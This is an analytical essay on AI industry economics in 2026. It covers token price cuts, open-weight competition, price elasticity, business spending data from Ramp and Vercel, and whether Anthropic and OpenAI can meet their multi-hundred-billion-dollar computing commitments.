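Ergo also shows how open weights limit what a seller can charge. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Two days after the release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, the cheapest only 10% below Amazon. The hosts may already be charging close to their costs, or they may have copied Amazon's price on the first day. Amazon's licence also restricts competition by requiring companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement before selling Ergo as a service. Amazon can still do well if the price falls, because it can give the model away and earn money from running it (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*).

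### Who still pays for the best model

Many customers kept buying flagship models after cheaper ones came close to matching them. In early September, Martindale (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models offered 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. Frontier models still made up about 45% of usage on Ramp's platform that month. If Ramp measures usage in tokens, and a frontier token costs five times as much as any other, that 45% accounts for about 80% of spending.

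Anthropic's average price per token jumped when it launched Fable 5, so a substantial part of its customers' spending must have moved to the more expensive model. Its quarterly revenue then rose by $5.4 billion despite price cuts, though new customers and heavier use contributed to the increase as well as upgrades.

Long tasks help explain why customers pay more for a model that scores only a few points higher. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 61% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98.4% of the time will finish 20%. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 60.1% and Ergo scored 20.5%, a gap of about the same size. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, but it shows how a small difference on short tests can become a large one in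 use.

On the same test, Anthropic's top model, Fable 5.2, completed 72.6% of the very long tasks, 12.5 percentage points more than Opus 5.5, but passed fewer of the ordinary coding tasks. Fable's list prices are twice as high ($8/$40 against $4/$20), so these results suggest it makes sense mainly for the longest work.

Open-weight models take a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. The agent task costs 40 cents on Ergo, at Amazon's cache price of 3 cents per million tokens, and $2.40 on Opus 5.5. If customers split their tokens equally between those two models, Ergo would get 14% of the money. With a third of the tokens, it would get 8%. OpenRouter's usage data probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market. Woolf describes OpenRouter as the place developers now go for open-weight models, while many companies buy closed models directly from the labs.

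### What a capability gain earns

Most improvements in 2026 let a lab keep its price or cut it by less, but not raise it. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output prices as the weaker model it replaced. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 on every benchmark Anthropic reported, but its input and output prices were the same and its cache reads were cheaper. The November flagships were better still and cost 20% less. Fable 5 was the main exception, since Anthropic could charge twice as much for it as for its Opus models.

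The largest premiums lasted for weeks. A customer running 1,000 agent tasks a day on GPT-6 Astra would have paid OpenAI $8,500 a day, compared with $1,200 for the same number of tokens on GPT-6.1 Sol. Over the 26 days before Sol's release, the difference comes to about $190,000. After that, OpenAI could collect the premium only from customers who needed Astra's small remaining advantage or had not got round to switching.

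A smaller premium over open-weight models lasts for months, and labs have to recover most of their development costs in that time. In the earlier example of a $5 billion model whose gross profit falls 10% a month, the lab needs seven months to break even. If an open-weight model of equal quality arrived after four months and ended that profit, the lab would lose $1.6 billion. If the lag is nearly eight months, as the private tests suggest, the lab would barely recover its money.

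## Whether spending rises when tokens get cheaper

Businesses that manage their spending through Ramp used more tokens in August and September 2026 than in the months before, but did not spend more on them. A lab can afford falling prices only if customers buy enough extra tokens to make up the difference.

### How much extra usage a price cut needs

Price elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the price goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and usage from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁, then

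*ε* = ln(*Q*₁/*Q*₀)/ln(*p*₀/*p*₁)

When the price halves and usage doubles, *ε* is 1 and revenue stays the same. Revenue rises after a price cut if *ε* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Gross profit also depends on how the cost of each token changes. Suppose a lab sells 100 trillion tokens at $1 per million, and they cost 40 cents per million to produce. Its revenue is $100 million and its gross profit is $60 million. The lab then halves its price.

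| Tokens sold after the cut | Revenue | Gross profit if the cost stays at 40 cents | Gross profit if the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 trillion | $75 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| 200 trillion | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| 300 trillion | $150 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| 600 trillion | $300 million | $60 million | $180 million |

If the cost per token halves too, doubling usage restores both revenue and gross profit. If the cost per token stays the same, the lab has to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. If it sold only three times as many, its revenue would rise by 50% but its gross profit would fall by 50%.

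Supporters of AI investment often answer worries about falling prices with the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task. In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the same effect in AI. An engine that needs half as much coal raises total coal use only if people run it more than twice as much. Likewise, cheaper tokens raise spending only if usage grows by a larger factor than the price falls, so growth in token use alone does not establish the paradox.

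Silicon Data's index has doubled since late 2025, probably because customers moved to more expensive models. Rogelberg also describes this as a doubling of spending, but the index measures price.

The consulting firm Bain has more useful figures. It found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption rose to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending would therefore have risen 2.75-fold, and the formula gives an elasticity of about 2.5. This overstates the effect of price, because models also improved that year and customers used them for new kinds of work. If usage would have tripled without the price cut, the lower price accounts for only a further 1.8-fold increase, and the elasticity is about 0.9. In that case, the labs would have taken in more money if they had not cut prices.

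Labs might have cut prices anyway. Demand for a single lab's models is more elastic than demand across the whole market, because a lab that cuts its prices also attracts its rivals' customers. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month.

### Flat spending among Ramp's customers

Kharazian said the August and September figures were the first in which Ramp had seen "token usage go up and token spend hold flat". *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October businesses' token spending rose only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If these figures cover the same weeks, usage grew 27 to 29%, and the price elasticity of usage was just above 1.

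The top 1% of businesses provide about 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from this market. Most are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Median spending in this group fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp cautioned that many engineers take August off and that the estimate for such a small group is volatile.

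Ramp had also just raised its July figure from about $7,400 as late transactions came in. August's first estimate was less than 3% below July's first estimate, so much of the reported fall may come from comparing a revised July figure with an unrevised August one. By October the median had reached $10,200, 28% above July. Total spending was nearly flat, so that rise is hard to explain unless the largest customers cut back while others in the group spent more, or Ramp's sample changed. The per-employee figures are therefore weak evidence of either a collapse or a recovery.

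### Rising spending through Vercel's gateway

Vercel's monthly index gives a more favourable picture. The May figures in this table come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the June figures from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures for spending and price from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). July's growth in tokens follows from that month's spending and price figures.

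| 2026, change from the month before | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | Almost +20% |
| June | +29% | +27% | About flat |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

July was the only month when spending rose while the price clearly fell. Over the three months, tokens and spending both grew about 2.5-fold, but the average price ended roughly where it had started, so most of this growth can't be a response to cheaper tokens.

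The large price falls came later. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a further drop of 23.2% in August. Woolf reports that by Vercel's October index, the price was 43% of its April level and total spending had been increasing. If that index runs to the end of September, as the earlier ones ran to the end of the previous month, the price fell about 57% in two months, and token use would have had to grow 2.3-fold to keep spending at its July level. Woolf gives no monthly spending figures for August or September, when Ramp's total was flat, so it is unclear how far the two sources disagree.

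They also measure different markets. Ramp's figures for the two labs cover what American businesses pay them, and engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Its token-level data come from a small number of heavy users, more than 1,300 businesses that together use over 100 trillion tokens a month (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). Vercel's gateway handles tens of trillions a month for more than 200,000 teams, mostly from applications already in use. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* found that the gateway's high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Spending through the gateway can also grow when a company moves existing traffic to it, which adds nothing to the labs' revenue.

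Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-weight models, but *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that at Vercel these models processed 56% of tokens in August and took 14% of estimated spending. On average, a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Open-weight models had taken under 4% of spending in June, so total spending had to grow about 12% by August for the closed models' revenue to stay level. It grew 37% in July alone. The labs' revenue through Vercel's gateway therefore probably rose over the summer, though by less than the number of tokens did.

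### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17 billion, despite lower prices. Its filing, which Nolan quotes, says price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. That is 3.4% of the roughly $17.6 billion the same usage would have brought in without them. Higher usage and other changes added about $6 billion, ten times as much as the price cuts cost.

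The 3.4% is far smaller than the 22% fall in Anthropic's average price on Ramp's platform between the start of August and early September. The filing's figure covers only price reductions and discounts, not the effects of switching models or heavier caching. Also, Fable 5.1, with its cheaper cache reads, was on sale for only 30 days of the quarter and Opus 5.5 for nine. Those lower prices will apply for the whole of the fourth quarter.

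Quarterly revenue can also rise sharply when growth within the quarter is weak. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters. If it grew at a steady monthly rate, it would have reached about $5 billion in June. Three months at that level would bring in $15.1 billion, so about two-thirds of the third-quarter increase would have occurred without any growth after June. The flat August and September in Ramp's data are therefore compatible with Anthropic's 47% growth for the quarter.

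OpenAI's monthly revenue later seems to have stalled, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI was taking in about $4.2 billion a month. Even if monthly revenue stays the same in December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because most of the increase came before October.

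Price cuts may explain part of the plateau. The much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out at the end of September, and OpenAI had shelved its October flagship. If OpenAI's average price across all sales had fallen 21%, as the price on Ramp's platform did, it would have needed 27% more usage to keep revenue flat. But much of OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions, which do not vary directly with the token price, so subscription growth must also have been weak or other sales must have fallen.

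### What multiplies token use

Token use had been growing quickly before the summer. OpenRouter's volume rose from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, according to the venture capital firm a16z's *State of AI*, and later exceeded a trillion a day. Ramp's 1,300 businesses now use as many tokens in a month as OpenRouter's customers did in a year at that point.

Agents are the main reason. They produced 59% of the tokens in Vercel's data for the seven months to April, a share that had doubled in six months. According to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by the journalist Derek Thompson, a typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer. If an agent takes twice as many steps, the conversation becomes twice as long and the agent rereads it twice as often, so cached tokens roughly quadruple.

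Spending rises more slowly than token use as an agent task gets longer. The task from the earlier sections uses 5.15 million tokens and costs $2.40 on Claude Opus 5.5. With twice as many steps, it would use about 20.3 million tokens, almost four times as many, and cost $6.80, or 2.8 times as much. Because token use grows faster than the number of steps, some of the growth reflects longer conversations rather than more completed work.

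Reasoning also adds tokens, especially when customers ask a model to think longer about a hard problem. But newer models often use fewer tokens for the same work, so the number of tokens per task can fall as well as rise.

Agents that run day and night without supervision could increase usage much more, but most businesses have not reached that point. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share would be 14.3% if use were spread evenly across the week, and its share of ordinary card transactions is 6.5%. Employees still seem to start and supervise most of the work. An agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon, but usage will depend on office hours until companies trust agents to work alone.

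Customer support is a newer source of demand. Its share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while spending by engineering teams fell from its summer high. Kharazian doubts that support can replace engineering as a source of growth, partly because chatbots can use cheaper, faster models.

### What holds spending down

If a company spends its full budget whatever the price, halving the price doubles usage and leaves spending unchanged. That is an elasticity of exactly 1, which is close to what Ramp found.

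Several large companies set limits after heavy spending in the spring. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Rogelberg. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use because employees were running throwaway tasks to climb it. Some of the spring's growth was therefore waste, and ending it cut spending without losing useful work. The same article cites a Bain survey of 951 large companies in which AI saved much less than projected, though most still planned to spend more.

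Uber and the other well-known cases may not be typical. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) drew on conversations with more than 50 business customers and concluded that reports of a spending wall were overstated, though budgets had become normal. They published in June, before the two flat months in Ramp's data.

A cap also matters less as prices fall. Uber's $1,500 cap would pay for about 176 of the agent tasks on Fable 5 at its June prices, and for 1,250 on GPT-6.1 Sol, or about 60 every working day. Few employees could check that many results. Once people run out of tasks worth giving to an agent, they leave part of the budget unspent, and further price cuts reduce the lab's revenue.

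Customers can also get more from a budget by sending routine work to cheaper models. But businesses had not stopped paying for better models in October, when Kharazian's data put frontier models' share of spending at 69.5%, up from 67.7% the month before. The conclusion that Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* drew from the slow uptake of Fable 5, that Anthropic had found "a new upper bound" on what businesses would pay, therefore seems too strong. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had made high performance cheaper by October, which suggests that price had held businesses back, rather than a lack of interest in stronger models.

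Computing capacity can limit usage even when customers are willing to pay. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough servers. It also reports that OpenAI offered to double its own limits when Anthropic restricted use at peak hours. But if capacity had been the main limit in the autumn, the labs would have had little reason to cut prices so sharply. Budgets and competition better explain the combination of falling prices and flat spending.

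### A pause or a lasting limit

Growth in the share of businesses paying for AI has paused before in Ramp's data. The share dipped in June 2025 and fell again in September, to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025). In November it was flat at 45%, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) suggested that the effect of the latest advances had faded and that another rapid rise would need a new advance. Woolf dates the rapid growth of coding agents to November 2025 as well, and by October 2026 the share had reached 56.8%. But the number of paying businesses is a poor guide to revenue when a few of them do most of the spending.

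For the same reason, the many companies that have yet to adopt AI may add little to the labs' revenue unless they come to use it as heavily as technology companies do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while a typical firm in the top 1% spends about 625 times as much per employee.

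The slowdown is probably real. Thompson quotes Kharazian saying that the average business spends 13 times as much on tokens as in January 2025. Even if that increase took until December 2026, spending grew by about 12% a month on average, which would have added 40% between July and October. In Ramp's figures, spending rose about 2% over those three months. Summer holidays cannot explain the slow growth in September and October, and the 8% correction to July's per-employee figure is too small to account for the difference.

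Three or four months of data are not enough to establish why growth slowed. Usage was still rising by more than a quarter in October, so customers had not run out of uses for tokens, at least while prices kept falling. They may have reached the most they are willing to spend, or they may be waiting for models that can do more valuable work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, too late to have much effect on these figures.

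Several months of steady prices would be more informative. If budgets are the limit, usage will level off along with spending. If companies keep finding work worth the cost, both will start to rise again.

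## Whether labs can meet their computing commitments if growth slows

Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year to September 2027. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in $67.8 billion over four quarters, so its sales must grow to cover these payments from revenue. OpenAI's plans depend even more heavily on growth.

### Why labs order computing years ahead

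A large data centre takes years to build because the developer needs a site, permits and a power connection before installing any chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that ordering too little computing could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave it unable to pay. The company therefore planned around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it should beat nine times out of ten if the forecasts are sound.

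Suppliers also need long contracts to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

Computing capacity rented at short notice costs more, probably because the supplier cannot be sure that anyone will rent the chips afterwards. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such capacity in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss. According to Nolan, it plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term computing from dedicated data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that partners will provide the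 sites and power, and that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at $900.9 billion on November 10. The table divides the later figure into three periods.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
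| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The heaviest payments therefore fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic's total computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to $39 billion a year.

At least $276.2 billion of the total will go to three cloud companies whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google by 2033, $110 billion for Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Microsoft contract early only if Microsoft breaks the terms, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

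AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including those three, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the November 2 total. Some of those agreements will lapse if the supplier can't get financing or permits. But the $213.8 billion includes only $4.3 billion due in the first year, so Anthropic could do little to reduce that year's bill.

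The $4.3 billion is surprisingly small, given that Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Later deals may have changed those terms. If they didn't, the schedule may leave out payments that Anthropic could avoid by cancelling, and keeping all its capacity would then cost more than $70.7 billion.

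Published totals for Anthropic vary widely because they cover different contracts.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for extra capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
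| $671.5 billion | Computing contracts at their maximum value, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not begun | EconoTimes |

Even the largest total leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. In June they had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn, which is 15% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the first year alone. Most of its other revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending.

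### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

AIStockWire puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion. Public documents do not disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of these contracts. That amount matches the combined value of its three largest deals: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) lists these deals from research by the investment firm Bernstein.

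Bernstein estimates that if every project goes ahead on schedule, OpenAI's disclosed deals will cost $614 billion by 2030 and annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI's own projection from July is higher, at $856 billion for computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), but it may include capacity that OpenAI has not yet ordered. In November OpenAI agreed to take another 457 megawatts over six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

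OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in from 2026 through 2030, even if its annual revenue grew from about $36 billion to $350 billion over that period, or 77% a year. If that growth started a year late but followed the same path, OpenAI would take in $314 billion less by the end of 2030. Unless it cut spending, its shortfall would more than double, to about $590 billion.

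### A one-year stress test

Compute efficiency (revenue divided by computing costs) is a simple test of whether Anthropic can afford its first year of payments. The result is approximate because the calculation treats the $70.7 billion as the year's whole computing bill, but some of the money is for other things, and cash payments can fall in a different year from the expenses they cover.

The second case assumes that token prices halve, customers don't use more tokens, and subscription revenue falls in proportion. Revenue would then be $33.9 billion a year.

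| Compute efficiency | Revenue needed | Multiple of third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion) | Multiple if prices halve ($33.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.7 billion | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | $120.2 billion | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | $141.4 billion | 2.1 | 4.2 |

An efficiency of 1 leaves nothing for staff or other costs. Excluding share-based pay and donations, those costs were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Anthropic would need about $89 billion of revenue to cover these costs and its computing, which is an efficiency of 1.26. Revenue would reach that total if it grew about 11% a quarter from the third-quarter level. Returning to an efficiency of 1.7, close to the third-quarter figure, would take growth of about 24% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so growth could slow considerably and Anthropic could still cover these costs for the year.

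If revenue didn't grow at all, Anthropic would be about $21 billion short of meeting its computing commitments. If prices also halved, it would be $55 billion short, or about $48 billion if subscriptions, which make up 21% of its revenue, kept their price.

It is a severe assumption that prices would halve and usage wouldn't grow. In the autumn, businesses on Ramp's platform used enough extra tokens to keep their spending roughly flat as prices fell. If Anthropic's customers did the same, the $21 billion gap would be the better estimate. The extra tokens would also cost little to serve, because Anthropic would already be paying for the chips.

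### How long the cash would last

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and $26 billion from a separate sale of shares to suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). The three amounts total $249.5 billion before fees.

These reserves could cover even the $55 billion gap more than four times over, but payments increase after the first year. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, other costs stayed at $18 billion and Anthropic signed no new contracts, it would use up about $241 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of its reserves. After 2030 the scheduled payments average $30 billion a year, so it would take in more than it spent. If revenue were $33.9 billion a year instead, the reserves would run out around September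 2029.

Amodei's cautious planning probably still assumes considerable growth. From late 2027, Anthropic's payments and other costs will average about $135 billion a year, twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. He also described the policy before Anthropic signed many of these contracts. AIStockWire traced $245 billion in commitments that the company signed or amended after June 2026.

### What a lab could do with spare capacity

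A lab can rent out chips it does not need. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid much more than the usual rate. But xAI was renting out capacity during a shortage. If growth slowed across the industry, many labs would have spare chips at once and rents would fall. A lab that paid $20 billion a year for capacity and sublet it at half price would lose $10 billion a year.

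A lab can also move computing from research to customers. Anthropic used about 27% of its computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If it moved half of the remainder, it could serve about 2.4 times as many tokens without renting more chips. This would be valuable if demand kept growing but investors stopped lending. It would help much less if customers stopped buying, because Anthropic owes the same rent however it uses the chips. Cutting research for long would also make its models less competitive.

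Cloud companies generally charge for capacity as they deliver it, so late delivery would reduce a lab's payments without any action by the lab. Suppliers would probably also agree to some contract changes. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion, equal to about 19% of the order backlog of Amazon's cloud business, so Amazon would have good reason to accept slower payments from a struggling Anthropic rather than force it into default.

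### How many years chips keep their value

The value of spare chips depends on how quickly newer ones replace them. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, even though Nvidia releases new products every two or three years. The companies disagree about how long their equipment lasts. In early 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers to five years.

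The gap in running costs between new and old chips supports Burry's concern. By SemiAnalysis' figures, generating tokens with DeepSeek R1 costs at least seven times as much on the older H100 as on a GB200 rack. If the newer chips were plentiful, H100 rents would have to fall by a similar factor to compete for that work. But chip rents rose in 2026 because all kinds of chips were scarce. Old chips could lose much of their value soon after the shortage ends.

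The useful life of a chip makes a large difference to what a provider must charge. If it borrows *P* at an annual interest rate *r* and repays the loan in *n* equal yearly payments, each payment is

*Pr*/(1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

The table applies this to $10 billion of chips that have no value at the end, using two interest rates from Anthropic's chip loan. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part, which Broadcom guarantees against most losses, and 8.5% on a part without Broadcom's support.

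| Interest rate | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | $3.72 billion a year | $2.36 billion a year | $2.02 billion a year |
| 8.5% | $3.92 billion a year | $2.54 billion a year | $2.20 billion a year |

Shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises their yearly cost by 58%, while the higher interest rate raises it by 8% with a five-year life. If token costs kept falling 4.6-fold a year, they would offset the 58% increase in about four months. But part of that fall comes from better chips, which also make existing ones obsolete sooner.

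A lab that rents its chips may still bear the risk that newer chips make them uneconomic. Under a five-year lease, Anthropic has to pay for years four and five even if that happens. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and would cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses.

### The fall in AI shares and the supply of capital

Investors became more worried about these risks in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

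The strongest companies could still raise money. The day after the sell-off, Deutscher (2026) reported OpenAI's new funding in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Later in the month, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its price range, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, though Tully had reported in October expectations of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, said it had all the financing it needed for its current round of investment, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

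OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic if investors become less willing to fund AI labs, because it is losing more money. In February it announced that it had raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Together with November's $11 billion, that is less than half of the $278 billion it expects to need by 2030. Some of this money comes from OpenAI's own suppliers. A slowdown in AI spending would reduce Nvidia's profits just as OpenAI needed more funding, although Nvidia would have a strong reason to keep such a large customer in business.

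If funding became scarcer, token prices could fall at first. Labs would still have to pay for capacity they had already ordered, and a lab with idle chips gains from any sale priced above the small extra cost of serving it. If a lab failed, its creditors could rent out its data centres cheaply to firms that host open-weight models.

Prices would be more likely to rise later, once a lack of new data centres made computing scarce again. Bernstein thinks the most vulnerable suppliers are specialist computing companies that depend on expensive loans and steady rents. If they stopped building, chip rents could rise a year or more later, when demand caught up with existing capacity. Labs short of cash might raise prices sooner, or end discounts and limit free use. They might also spend less on new models, which would slow the fall in the price of a given level of ability even if no list price went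 up.

### Firms that can pay from other profits

Google is in a stronger position because it can pay for AI research with profits from its other businesses. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If demand for its models slowed, it could use some of its chips for search and advertising or rent them to cloud customers. It could also reduce its research spending for a year without persuading outside investors to cover a loss.

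Even the largest technology companies have limited money to spend on AI. Epoch AI estimated in May that data-centre investment was taking up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction. Radar Digital reported that Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share offering in October to pay for AI.

The cloud companies' other profits also depend partly on the labs. Amazon has contracts worth $248 billion with OpenAI and Anthropic. If its order backlog of about $578 billion includes the full value of these contracts, they make up 43% of it. Google is due at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic and has guaranteed part of the rent on data centres that Anthropic will use. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a competitor but also one of its largest customers, and it might have to pay some of Anthropic's rent.
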